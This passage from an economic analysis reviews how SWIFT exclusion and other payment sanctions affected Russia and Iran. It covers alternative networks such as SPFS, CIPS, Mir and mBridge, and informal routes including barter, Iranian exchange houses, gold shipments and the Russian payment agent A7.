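Before 2022 Russian firms priced most of their imports in dollars and euros. By the end of 2023 they had switched much of this pricing to yuan (renminbi), particularly in trade with China. Jiao and Wei examine whether the switch protected firms from the effects of losing access to SWIFT.

The estimated fall in imports from China depends on the share priced in yuan. For customers of the March banks, it is 14 percent where none of the trade was in yuan and disappears at a share of about 89 percent. For customers of the June banks, it disappears at a share of 31 percent. Pricing in yuan helped much less when a Western bank withdrew. Even with all trade in yuan, imports from China by those banks' customers would have fallen by an estimated 31 percent or so, compared with 38 percent with none.

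Firms chose their own currency, so these results don't prove that switching to the yuan saved the trade. The importers that switched may have had closer ties to Chinese suppliers and done better anyway. The records also show only the currency on the invoice. A Russian oil company can price a cargo in dollars and accept yuan for it, which may be why Jiao and Wei find no clear benefit for exports. According to public reports, the yuan's share of settlement in trade between Russia and China was 75 percent in the first half of 2023.

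Outside trade with China, Jiao and Wei find no reliable evidence that using the partner's currency softened the effect of the SWIFT bans on importers. Indian suppliers had less use for roubles than Chinese suppliers had for yuan. Matvos and Neiman likewise find that banks in heavily sanctioned countries turned to the yuan even when the banks themselves were not sanctioned, but that the shift elsewhere was minimal on average.

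Jiao and Wei also looked for barter. Firms that both import from a country and export to it could swap goods without a payment, so they should have lost less trade than other firms. Jiao and Wei did not find this consistently. After the March ban, firms that traded with China in both directions lost more of their imports than other firms did, but some exporters to India and Turkey did better if they also imported from there. They conclude that barter played no significant role, though their test could miss swaps that a middleman arranged between several firms, and it ends in 2023.

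### What the comparison says about the national total

A comparison between banks could easily count trade as lost when a firm had only switched banks. If an importer left VTB for Gazprombank and kept buying the same pumps, VTB's trade would fall but Russia's wouldn't. Jiao and Wei avoid this error by assigning every firm to the bank it used in 2017, so the importer's purchases still count as those of a VTB customer.

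Their method doesn't account for trade that shifts from one firm to another. Suppose that before the ban, customers of the banks to be disconnected import $100 million of pumps in total, and so do customers of other banks. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Disconnected banks' customers | Other banks' customers | Russia's actual loss | Loss implied by the comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
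| Competitors take over some orders | $80 million | $110 million | $10 million | $27 million |
| Foreign banks avoid all Russians | $60 million | $80 million | $60 million | $25 million |

The comparison uses the ratio of the two groups' imports. In the first case, imports by the disconnected banks' customers end up 27 percent below those of their competitors, although Russia has lost only 5 percent of its pumps. In the second case, the comparison leaves out the damage that both groups share. Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned banks also lost Western connections, so some shared damage did occur.

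Trade with India illustrates the first error. Exports to India by customers of the three June banks fell 61 percent relative to other firms' exports. Yet Russia's total exports to India grew rapidly in the same period, because India was buying oil that Europe no longer wanted. Other exporters evidently more than made up for what those customers lost.

The national import figures support the same conclusion. Russia's customs service put goods imports at about $293 billion in 2021, $259 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023. The fall in 2022 was about half of the $66 billion loss that Jiao and Wei's estimates imply, and imports had recovered most of it by 2023. Imports might have grown without the sanctions, so the true loss was probably larger than the recorded fall. But the $66 billion is better read as the trade that customers of the affected banks lost to both sanctions and competitors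 than as the fall in Russia's total imports.

Two features of the data add to the uncertainty. About 91 percent of firms kept the same main bank from one year to the next in 2016 and 2017. At that rate, only about 63 percent would still have been with their 2017 bank when the bans began. Assigning firms to the wrong bank makes the groups look more alike and the effect look smaller. The method also seems to leave out firms that began trading with a country after 2017, since they had no bank there to be assigned to. An example is an importer that first turned to China in 2022 because trading with Germany had become too difficult.

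### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Russia lost more imports than their dollar value shows, because prices rose. In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, a review of several recent studies, Bank of Finland economist Simola (2026) reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose by 40 to 60 percent more than prices of other goods, and that those from Central Asia doubled. An importer who pays 50 percent more and spends the same amount gets a third fewer goods. In surveys, Russian companies often said that the substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, were of lower quality. Export controls probably account for much of the price increase, but the cost of payment adds to it.

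Russia's total exports overstate what it could buy with them, because a cargo can appear in the trade figures before anyone has paid for it in usable money. Simola cites research from 2025 which found that payment difficulties had left much of Russia's export revenue stuck as trade credit, which foreign buyers owe but the Russian side can't use to pay its own foreign debts. Simola also cites a study of records from the euro area's system for large payments, which found that flows into and out of Russian bank accounts had fallen sharply.

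Russia's exports fell from 30 percent of its output in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. This fall doesn't measure the effect of exclusion from payment systems either, because war spending raised output, which lowers the percentage even if exports stay the same, and Western governments had banned imports of Russian coal, steel and gold. Simola considers it very difficult to isolate the effect of sanctions on Russian output, partly because the government supported the economy between 2022 and 2025 with measures worth 12 to 13 percent of a year's output.

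The EU kept adding banks after Jiao and Wei's data end, and by July 2026 its stricter transaction ban covered more than 100. The later additions may have less effect than the first, because by then most importers had moved to payment agents and smaller foreign banks that the EU ban doesn't bind. Their effect will also be hard to separate from that of other events. In January 2026, for instance, the EU stopped buying fuel refined from Russian crude in other countries, as KSE Institute's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026) describes, and an energy crisis was disrupting the oil market in the same months.

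### Which predictions survive

Neither country's trade collapsed, which counts against the claim that disconnecting a country's main banks from SWIFT will stop its economy. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a nearly complete exclusion would do so, because many Russian banks stayed connected in 2022 and Iran could still sell oil to China. Supporters of this view also predict that banks will refuse business that no one has forbidden. The evidence from Russia supports that prediction, since the voluntary withdrawal of Western banks seems to have reduced its trade more than the SWIFT bans did.

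If the remaining channels keep the economy going, as that view holds, each new ban should also do more damage than the last. The June ban did reduce imports from the West by more than the March ban. But it included Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and its customers' imports from the rest of the world didn't fall at all. Western trade was becoming harder to pay for while other trade was adapting.

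The view that exclusion works like a tax explains that adaptation well. Russian importers paid more, switched currencies and found new suppliers, and the dollar value of imports had nearly recovered by 2023. The view explains two other findings less well. First, most of the loss from the SWIFT bans came from firms that stopped a trade altogether, so the average importer's experience is a poor guide to a small importer's. Second, Iran's losses accumulated for decades. Its economy adapted fairly quickly to each new round of sanctions, according to Laudati and Pesaran, but governments kept imposing more, and a loss of 1 or 2 percentage points of growth a year becomes very large over a generation.

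If the third view is right, Iran should have lost a larger share of its trade after 2012 than Russia did after 2022, and it did. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within two years, while the volume of Russia's oil exports stayed fairly steady until late 2025. But Western governments were trying to keep Iranian oil off the market in 2012, whereas they wanted Russian oil to keep flowing because they feared a jump in world prices, so they capped its price and let ships carry it. The difference in losses therefore reflects the sanctioning governments' aims as much as third parties' responses.

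The differences between Russia's trading partners are stronger evidence for the third view. The March ban on seven banks reduced Russia's imports from China by 5 percent and its imports from dozens of other neutral countries by 35 percent. China, however, had a currency that Russian firms could both earn and spend, and banks willing to handle it.

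## Replacement networks for bank messages and cards

Russia's remaining trade depended on foreign banks that could still refuse to handle it. A government that fears exclusion can try to reduce this risk by building its own payment network. Russia, China and Iran have done so, and in 2019 three European governments set up a channel to protect their trade with Iran from American sanctions.

Copying SWIFT is fairly easy. Its message standards are public, as Cipriani and colleagues point out, so sanctions can't stop another network from using them. But the messages only carry instructions to banks, so a country that replaces only the messaging network still needs foreign banks to hold its money and follow its instructions.

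### Russia's SPFS

Russia's central bank developed SPFS, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages, after Western politicians threatened in 2014 to remove Russia from SWIFT. SPFS carries messages in SWIFT's format or as free text, but it does not settle payments. When a Moscow bank uses SPFS to ask a bank in Kyrgyzstan to pay a local supplier, the Kyrgyz bank will pay only if the Moscow bank has money in an account there, or if the Kyrgyz bank is willing to accept roubles in an account in Moscow.

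SPFS had 573 members in mid-2026, down from 584 at the end of 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Of those 584, 177 were foreign and came from 24 countries, as the Russian state news agency TASS reported. That was a large increase from April 2022, when Nölke counted 52 foreign banks in 12 countries. (Cipriani and colleagues put the number of countries at 52 that month, which is hard to square with the later total of 24 and looks like a confusion of banks with countries.)

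SWIFT has about 20 times as many members as SPFS, but its advantage is larger than that because the value of a messaging network depends on which pairs of banks it connects. A network with *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. SPFS has about 164,000 possible pairs, while SWIFT, with 11,500 members, has about 66 million, or 400 times as many. Most of those pairs never do business, but a Russian importer that finds a new supplier in Brazil can be nearly certain that the supplier's bank uses SWIFT and not SPFS.

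SPFS is more useful inside Russia. About 20 percent of domestic transfers went through it in 2021, according to Cipriani and colleagues, so Russian banks that lost SWIFT the next year could still send each other messages. The number of SPFS messages fell by 11 percent in 2025. The Bank of Russia said this was because some large banks had temporarily moved their traffic to its own payment system. That explanation is plausible because most SPFS messages are domestic.

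Iran has had its own messaging system since 2013. In January 2023 Iran and Russia agreed to connect their systems so that their banks could send each other payment messages without SWIFT. The connection does not help with settlement. Trade between the two countries was worth less than $5 billion in 2024, and an Iranian exporter paid in roubles can spend them easily only on Russian goods.

President Vladimir Putin urged African governments to adopt SPFS in October 2026. He also wanted Russian and African banks to open branches in each other's countries, which would help with settlement. Russia had allowed foreign banks to open branches there for more than a year by then, but Interfax reported that none had.

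### Penalties for joining SPFS

Since 25 June 2024, the EU has banned European banks outside Russia from using SPFS. That November, the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might treat joining the system as a "red flag" and was prepared to act more aggressively against those that did.

The EU also lists banks in other countries that use SPFS and bans European banks and companies from doing business with them. Two Belarusian banks, BelVEB and Belgazprombank, were already listed by autumn 2025, and the EU then added the Belarusian Alfa-Bank, VTB Bank and Sber Bank, according to Reform.news' *New EU Sanctions Package Targets Belarusian Banks*. That round also targeted a bank in Kazakhstan, according to the EU diplomatic service's *19th package of sanctions against Russia*.

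In April 2026 the EU listed four more banks, in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, some of them for helping Russia in other ways. In July, EEAS's *21st package of sanctions* added a Kyrgyz bank with links to SPFS. The EU has listed at most 11 banks for links to SPFS, which has 177 foreign members. Several of the Belarusian banks listed belonged to Russian banks that were already under sanctions, so they had little European business to protect.

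The threat of being listed may matter more than the list itself. Five foreign financial institutions got off the list in April 2026 by promising not to resume the sanctioned activity, according to the law firm PwC Legal. At least once they had lost their European business, they evidently valued it more than their Russian business. SPFS membership has fallen slightly, but this is weak evidence that the threat works, because Russian banks also leave the system when they merge or close.

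### China's CIPS

The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. Like SPFS, CIPS carries messages between banks, but it also settles payments in yuan. Direct participants have accounts in the system and can send messages through it. All other members are indirect participants and have to go through a direct participant.

Suppose a bank in Kenya, an indirect participant in CIPS, wants to pay a factory in Shanghai 1 million yuan. It sends an instruction, usually over SWIFT, to a direct participant where it keeps yuan. The direct participant enters the payment in CIPS, which lowers the direct participant's balance and raises the balance of the factory's bank. The factory's bank then credits the factory. The payment avoids American banks and the dollar, but usually not SWIFT.

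In 2022 SWIFT messages accompanied an estimated 80 percent of CIPS payments. In *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, Steil infers that many messages have since moved from SWIFT to CIPS. Direct participants in CIPS rose from 139 to 193, and the yuan's share of payments on SWIFT fell while payments through CIPS grew.

The change looks smaller when measured by membership. Chorzempa and Spielberger (2025) use the indirect participants' share of membership as a rough measure of how many members still send their messages over SWIFT. The table extends their calculation with launch figures from Zhou's *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (2026) and 2026 figures from FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments research firm.

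| Date | Direct participants | Indirect participants | Indirect share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch, 2015 | 19 | 176 | 90% |
| March 2024 | 140 | 1,371 | 91% |
| March 2026 | 194 | 1,597 | 89% |

About nine in ten CIPS members depended on a direct participant, as they had when the system began. Steil could still be right about the value of payments, since a few large banks can handle much of the money. FXC Intelligence says that CIPS still relies on SWIFT for a large proportion of its transactions but gives no percentage. That proportion has probably fallen below 80 percent since 2022, though nobody seems to have measured it directly.

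China is trying to attract more direct participants abroad. Zhou reports that the first foreign-invested institutions in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia joined as direct participants in 2025. Since February 2026, a foreign direct participant has been able to hold its funds through any qualified direct participant, not necessarily a bank in mainland China.

CIPS handled 180.2 trillion yuan in 2025, only 3 percent more than in 2024. The daily average then jumped to a record 920 billion yuan in March 2026, after the American attacks on Iran. FXC Intelligence mentions reports of greater demand for yuan to settle oil deals and to pay Iran's tolls in the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the jump was temporary, as the daily average was back to 674 billion yuan by May, 5 percent above a year earlier.

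The Wall Street Journal cited figures from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, showing that CIPS handled an average of about $115 billion a day from late February to late May. The same report put payments described in SWIFT messages at more than $5 trillion a day. The totals overlap because many CIPS payments also use SWIFT, but CIPS handled only a few percent as much money.

A payment network can do little if its member banks fear sanctions, as the winter of 2023–24 showed. CIPS was working normally, and several Russian banks were indirect participants, but large Chinese banks still withdrew from Russian business after the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023. CIPS's direct participants also include big American and European banks, which have to obey their own governments' sanctions.

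CIPS also gives China the power to exclude its users from payments, much as the United States can exclude users of the dollar. If a Russian importer pays only in yuan through Chinese banks, China could cut it off instead of the United States. China has had no reason to cut Russia off so far. Chorzempa and Spielberger attribute about a third of the growth in the yuan's international use to Russian efforts to avoid the dollar.

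These alternatives have not displaced SWIFT. *The war's collateral damage*, published in March 2022 by IESE Insight, from a Spanish business school, predicted "the end of SWIFT as we know it". It was right that exclusion would encourage rivals, but they have mostly grown alongside SWIFT. SWIFT carried an average of 37.7 million messages a day in 2020, and its own *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports double-digit growth for 2025 and a record of more than 68 million messages in one day. Kevin Wong, who runs SWIFT's business in Asia and the Pacific, described CIPS as complementary in July 2026, according to Su's *SWIFT Can Complement China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, APAC CEO Says*. Wong has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Chinese central bank also describes SWIFT as a global public good.

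### INSTEX and trade between Europe and Iran

France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in January 2019. They wanted to preserve the nuclear agreement with Iran after the United States had left it, and to let European companies trade with Iran without sending money there. INSTEX was a clearing house meant to match payments inside Europe, while a partner company in Iran matched payments there.

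Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a French firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Normally, the hospital would pay the German firm and the French firm would pay the grower. Through INSTEX, the French firm would instead pay the German firm, and the hospital would pay the grower. This would settle both debts without any bank having to send money between Europe and Iran.

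INSTEX could offset payments only to the extent that trade was balanced. If European firms sold Iran €6 million of goods and bought €1 million, INSTEX could offset €1 million, and the other €5 million would have to come from another source. In 2019 the EU sold Iran roughly six times as much as it bought. Oil sales would have filled the gap, but European companies had stopped buying Iran's oil because of the American sanctions.

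INSTEX completed one known transaction, a shipment of medical goods to Iran in March 2020, more than a year after its founding. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in March 2023 and accused Iran of repeatedly blocking its work for political reasons. Iranian officials had complained that a channel without oil money was of little use.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither explains European companies' lack of interest. INSTEX hid payments from American banks, but it didn't hide the trade from the American government, so a large manufacturer with customers in the United States still risked penalties if the Treasury objected to its business in Iran. Companies selling exempt goods such as medicine faced less risk, but some could still find a bank to handle the payment and so had less need for INSTEX.

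INSTEX is good evidence that third parties decide the outcome. Three of the world's largest economies supported the channel, and the technical problem was simple, but they couldn't make private companies use it.

### mBridge and BRICS plans

A more ambitious design, mBridge, would remove correspondent banks. Central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on its shared ledger. A Thai bank could pay an Emirati bank by exchanging digital baht for digital dirhams there, and the exchange would settle the payment without SWIFT or a dollar account.

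mBridge began in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia's joined later. The Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks, helped to develop it but left on 31 October 2024, as Monexus (2026) recounts. Chorzempa and Spielberger say it left because it could not risk appearing to help countries evade sanctions. Its general manager at the time, Agustín Carstens, denied that the reason was political and said the project was mature enough for its members to run.

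mBridge's members have kept it going. China's central bank reported that mBridge had processed about 387 billion yuan by November 2025, about 95 percent in digital yuan. CIPS handles more than that on an average day. People use the digital yuan much more within China, where payments had reached 14.2 trillion yuan by September 2025, according to Ledger Insights' *China’s digital yuan CBDC processes $2 trillion. mBridge scale revealed*. Neither Russia nor Iran is a member of mBridge. To admit them, the member central banks would have to accept the risk of secondary sanctions on the banks that use it.

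Russia has proposed a similar system, sometimes called BRICS Bridge, for BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India's central bank had suggested linking the members' digital currencies. Little has come of such plans. Vansteenkiste (2025), a set of slides on alternatives to the Western payment systems, described the record as a "flurry of announcements, few concrete initiatives".

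Even if every member joined, a shared ledger would not fix trade imbalances. Suppose Russia sells India $60 billion of goods a year and buys $5 billion. The ledger could settle the payments instantly, but Russian exporters would still be left with $55 billion in rupees, far more than they could spend on Indian goods. They would have to hold the rupees, invest them in India or find someone to exchange them.

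### Why Russian bank cards kept working at home

Russia has had much more success replacing card networks. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard abruptly stopped serving customers of Bank Rossiya and a few other banks after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea. Customers' cards stopped working even when the shop, the customer and both their banks were in Russia. The authorities responded that year by creating a domestic switch, the National Payment Card System (NSPK, from its Russian initials). The central bank is its only shareholder.

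Russian law then required card payments inside the country to go through NSPK, including those made with Visa and Mastercard cards. When a customer in Kazan buys groceries with a Visa card, NSPK processes the payment instead of Visa, and the banks settle in roubles at the Bank of Russia.

Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022. Their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and their cards from foreign banks stopped working in Russia. But Russians could still use their old cards inside the country, because NSPK had been handling domestic card payments for about seven years. Visa and Mastercard cards still made up just under 17 percent of the market in May 2026, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). The Bank of Russia would like them to disappear because NSPK bears the cost of supporting them.

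NSPK also runs Mir, a Russian card brand whose first cards appeared in December 2015. Mir spread slowly until the government required state employers to pay wages onto Mir cards, according to DL News' *Russia’s digital ruble will undercut its own card payment system, says analyst*. Even so, Mir had only 25.7 percent of the card market at the end of 2021. The departure of Visa and Mastercard increased its use far more. In 2024 Mir cards accounted for about two-thirds of all card transactions, and by January 2025 they made up 400.6 million of the 515.8 million cards of all kinds, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025). That December, the head of NSPK said there were 475 million Mir cards, www1.ru (2025) reported.

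SBP, the central bank's system for instant transfers, gives Russians a second way to pay electronically in shops without relying on Visa or Mastercard. People used it for 3.7 billion purchases in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

The domestic switch succeeded because the Russian government had authority over everyone it needed, so it did not depend on foreign cooperation. It could order banks to connect and state employers to use Mir, and the banks already settled with each other at the central bank. The government also had time, since the main cutoff came eight years after the warning. A country that lost Visa and Mastercard without a domestic switch would have to connect hundreds of banks while shoppers' cards were failing.

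### Why Mir failed abroad

Outside Russia, a Mir card works only if a local bank agrees to accept it. Five Turkish banks accepted Mir in the summer of 2022, when Turkey was one of the few popular destinations still open to Russian tourists. On 15 September the US Treasury warned that foreign banks making new or expanded agreements with NSPK, which runs Mir, risked helping Russia to evade sanctions. Two large private banks, İşbank and DenizBank, suspended Mir within days, and the three state-owned banks had done the same by the end of the month.

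The Treasury had not punished any of the Turkish banks, and Turkey's government had not joined the sanctions. But the small fees the banks would have earned on tourists' hotel bills and restaurant meals were not worth risking their dollar business. Banks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam also suspended or restricted Mir that month.

In February 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on NSPK. Most banks in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan stopped accepting Mir that spring, although both countries have close economic ties to Russia. The EU also barred its companies from dealing with Mir or SBP, effective 25 January 2026, according to Interfax (2025). Mir still works in a few places, including Belarus and two breakaway regions of Georgia that depend on Russia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

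China's card network, UnionPay, was also only a partial substitute. Some Russian banks began issuing its cards in 2022, but in April of that year Russian media reported that UnionPay was refusing to work with sanctioned banks. Although China was friendly to Russia, UnionPay had foreign business to protect.

Sanctions were probably not the only obstacle. A hotel in Antalya accepts Visa because guests from almost every country carry it, whereas only Russians carry Mir. A new card network therefore brings foreign shops few customers, even when their banks face no threat of sanctions. But the Turkish banks had already connected to Mir and dropped it within two weeks of the warning, so in Turkey the threat was decisive.

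### Iran's Shetab

Iran also has separate systems for payments at home and abroad, but its domestic network did not begin as an emergency replacement. The central bank launched Shetab, which connects Iranian banks' cash machines and cards, in 2002. By then, Visa and Mastercard had no business in Iran to withdraw. A related system, Shaparak, handles card payments in shops.

Djavad Salehi-Isfahani, an economist at Virginia Tech, says in American Banker's *Inside Iran's payments system* that Iran's networks for bank messages and cards both work well inside the country. When the government raised energy prices in 2010, it gave households bank cards so it could send them compensation, and cash machines spread to the villages. By 2018 Iran had 88.7 cash machines per 100,000 adults. Many Iranians also transfer money to each other by card.

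Foreign visitors can't use Visa or Mastercard in Iran, though they can get a local card when they arrive. Iranians can't normally use their own cards abroad. In November 2024 Iran and Russia began linking their card networks, Shetab and Mir, and the first stage let Iranians withdraw roubles from cash machines in Russia. Later stages were meant to let Russians use Mir cards in Iran and Iranians pay in Russian shops. The link could help tourists travelling between the two countries, but other card networks had already left both, and it doesn't make either country's cards usable elsewhere.

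The success of both domestic networks limits what exclusion can do. In a country with its own card-payment switch, losing Visa and Mastercard doesn't stop wages or grocery purchases. But the switch doesn't help the country pay for imported grain or medicine, because shops and foreign suppliers depend on different systems.

### Sanctioned judges in The Hague

A sanctioned person living in a country without a domestic card network has less protection than an ordinary Russian in Moscow. In 2025 the United States sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, because it objected to the court's investigations of Israelis and Americans. The court is in the Netherlands, where the judges had broken no law.

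Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, described the effects to the newspaper Le Monde that November. American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. He could not use cards that ran on American networks, and he said some European banks also closed the accounts of people under sanctions. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards.

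The Netherlands replaced its own debit card network, PIN, with Mastercard's and Visa's at the end of 2011. Dutch shoppers can pay online directly from their bank accounts through iDEAL, a local service, but most card payments in shops depend on an American company. A Russian official under US sanctions could still buy groceries in Moscow with a Mir card, because Mir is Russia's own network.

The judges could still make payments, but with difficulty. They could use cash, have someone else book a hotel, and make transfers if their bank was willing. But they could do little to restore their access, whereas a country can negotiate with other governments or build a domestic switch. Their accounts show what exclusion can do to a person, but they are too small and unusual a group for us to infer how often it has these effects.

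American law required American companies to refuse the judges' business. European banks had no such duty under EU law, so those that closed accounts were over-complying or protecting their own dollar business. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with particular American sanctions. Guillou asked the EU to apply it to the measures against the court, but the EU had not done so by the end of 2025.

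### Europe's reliance on American cards

The judges' experience added to European officials' existing worry about relying on international card networks. These networks, mainly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61 percent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, according to the European Central Bank, and 13 of the area's 20 countries had no national card network. In April 2025 Christine Lagarde, the bank's president, said that Europe needed its own means of digital payment.

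One private response is Wero, a payment app that a group of European banks launched in 2024. It moves money directly between bank accounts without a card network. It began with transfers between people in Germany, France and Belgium, and its owners planned to add online purchases and then payments in shops. The operators of several national payment apps, including Spain's Bizum, have been working with Wero's owners to link their systems.

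The public response is the digital euro, central bank money that people could spend from a phone or card. In October 2025 the European Central Bank said it aimed to be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if the EU passed the necessary law in 2026. Shops have little reason to accept a new payment method until many customers use it, a problem that Mir had abroad and Wero still faces. The plan would solve this by requiring most shops that take digital payments to accept the digital euro.

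Europe has advantages that Russia lacked abroad. Its governments can regulate the banks and shops involved, and its banks already settle with each other in euros at their own central banks. It also still has access to Visa and Mastercard, so it can build a replacement while existing cards keep working. But Europe depends on decisions by 27 governments and many competing banks, so it moves more slowly than a country whose central bank can order everyone to connect.

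These projects would have only partly helped the judges. Wero requires a bank account, and banks would also distribute the digital euro to most users. A bank too afraid of American penalties to keep a judge as a customer would probably not offer that judge a European payment app either. To protect such people, the EU would also have to make banks keep their accounts open and make the banks less afraid of the American response.

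## Barter, payment agents, cryptocurrency and cash

A country's own payment network can't pay a factory abroad unless a bank there cooperates. Russian and Iranian traders have therefore also used informal routes, including barter, intermediaries, gold shipments and crypto tokens. These routes lend some support to the view that sanctions can always be evaded and exclusion only raises costs, but a route that depends on foreign banks can fail when those banks become wary of the risk. One can judge how independent a route is by tracing a payment to the final supplier, checking what the supplier receives, and identifying who could have refused along the way.

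### Goods for goods

Barter needs no payment, so no bank can block it, but each side has to want what the other offers. In September 2025 Reuters identified eight barter deals involving Russian companies, including one that exchanged Chinese cars for Russian wheat. Customs officials valued one swap of flax seed for household appliances at about $100,000. Deals of this size make little difference to Russia, which imports goods worth well over $250 billion a year. Jiao and Wei found no significant role for barter in customs records up to 2023.

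Governments can go further by offsetting debts. Sri Lanka owed Iran about $250 million for oil it had bought years earlier, and agreed in 2021 to repay the debt in tea at $5 million a month. Under the plan, the Sri Lankan side would pay tea exporters in rupees and Iranian tea importers would pay Iran's state oil company in rials, so no money would have to move between the two countries. But repayment would take about 50 months at that rate, and Iran would receive only tea for its oil.

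In the largest known arrangement, Iran exchanges oil for construction. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that a Chinese oil buyer deposited money with Chuxin, a little-known Chinese financing company, which paid Chinese contractors for building work in Iran. Sinosure, a Chinese state insurer, covered the projects. Up to $8.4 billion passed through this channel in 2024, about a fifth of the estimated value of Iran's oil exports that year.

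For Iran this resembles barter, because it ships oil and gets roads, but the contractor is paid in money in China. The channel doesn't need the dollar or an Iranian bank, but the Chinese government could close it quickly because a state insurer supports it. Its cost is hard to measure. If a contractor charges $120 million for a road that another firm would have built for $100 million, Iran loses a sixth of its money without anyone recording a commission. Iran can't easily refuse such a price, because it can spend this money only on Chinese contractors.

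### Iran's exchange houses

For other purchases, Iran relies on exchange houses, which deal in foreign currency and control front companies abroad. Iran sells most of its oil for yuan, and the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Shadow Banking Networks Moving Billions in Foreign Currency* explains that exchange houses convert this income into currencies that are easier to spend.

Suppose an Iranian exporter has 7 million yuan, about $1 million, in a front company's account in Hong Kong. An importer in Isfahan owes the same amount to a factory in southern China. An exchange house collects rials from the importer and gives them to the exporter, and the front company pays the factory. No money enters or leaves Iran. The factory receives an ordinary bank transfer from a company with no visible connection to Iran.

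INSTEX relied on the same kind of offsetting, but the exchange houses have oil money and hide their customers.

Iranian shadow banking networks still depend on banks, including American ones. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, identified about $14.7 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that may have been linked to these networks. The most common route, worth about $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates. Another $922 million went from banks in Britain to the Emirates.

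These figures come from suspicious activity reported by American financial institutions. An earlier FinCEN analysis found that about $9 billion of suspected Iranian payments passed through correspondent accounts in the United States in 2024. The new total is equivalent to $8.8 billion a year, so the pace had barely changed. The true total could be lower, because some of the flagged payments may be legitimate, or much higher, because American banks never see many payments in yuan. But Iran's intermediaries were evidently still using the dollar system that is supposed to exclude them.

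The route is expensive. Azad reports that intermediaries could keep as much as 20 percent of the money they brought home from China. Theft may add to the cost. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime’s Global Clandestine Currency Networks* says that Iran is losing substantial sums to corruption and mismanagement in this system. The Treasury wants Iran's partners to believe this, but the claim is plausible because an exporter that has hidden its ownership of a company in Dubai can hardly sue when the nominal owner takes the money.

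Closing the route depends on deterring the banks that hold the accounts. Under Operation Economic Outcast, the campaign that Bessent announced in August 2026, FinCEN proposed to end Banque Misr UAE's access to American correspondent banks. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* accuses the bank of processing billions of dollars in suspected transactions for Iran in two and a half years. The campaign started with the Emirati end of the largest route, not the Chinese end. By mid-September the Treasury had not sanctioned any Chinese bank under the campaign, according to Al-Monitor's *US sanctions Iranian crypto exchange BitBank over Hormuz payments* (2026).

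### Gold and banknotes

Gold has value without an entry in any bank's books, and a seller can accept it without knowing where it came from. A single cargo plane could carry $1 billion of gold, which weighs just under eight tonnes at $4,000 an ounce.

Iran used gold on a large scale in 2012 to get around payment sanctions. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which went into accounts at Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. Sanctions made it hard to send the money to Iran, so Iran's agents bought gold with it, and couriers carried the gold out of Turkey, much of it through Dubai. Turkey's recorded gold exports to Iran rose from about $50 million in 2011 to $6.5 billion in 2012.

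Although the gold itself could change hands without a bank, the trade relied on Halkbank to hold the lira and on Turkey's government to let the gold leave the country. An American law that took effect in July 2013 made those who sold gold to Iran liable to penalties, and in 2018 a New York jury convicted a Halkbank executive of helping Iran evade sanctions.

Venezuela's payment to Iran in 2020 came closer to independence from international payment systems. Bloomberg reported that Venezuela loaded about nine tonnes of gold, worth some $500 million, onto planes bound for Tehran in return for help with its refineries. Both governments were already under American sanctions and had little more to lose. Iran would still have had to sell the gold before it could pay for most imports.

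Physical banknotes have played a smaller part in foreign trade. Reuters found in customs records that about $2.3 billion in dollar and euro notes reached Russia between March 2022 and the end of 2023, after the United States and the EU had banned their export there. That was less than half a percent of Russia's spending on imports in that period, and Russians probably wanted many of the notes for travel and savings. A supplier paid in banknotes also has to explain them to a bank, unless it can spend them as cash.

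### A7 and its owners

Russia has organised its largest informal payment route around A7, a payment agent. Promsvyazbank (PSB), a state bank that serves the defence industry, launched A7 in October 2024. Meduza's *For Russia’s sanctions-busting A7 payment service, international transfers start with bags* (2026) reports that PSB owns 49 percent. Ilan Shor, a businessman convicted of fraud in Moldova, owns the controlling stake, and the state development corporation VEB supports the company.

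In *To Evade Sanctions, the Kremlin Turns to a Convicted Money Launderer*, Thomas (2025) concludes that Shor's experience was an advantage to the state bank that chose him as a partner. Shor was convicted over a scheme that took about $1 billion from Moldovan banks through a network of foreign shell companies, and according to Thomas, A7 moves money in much the same way.

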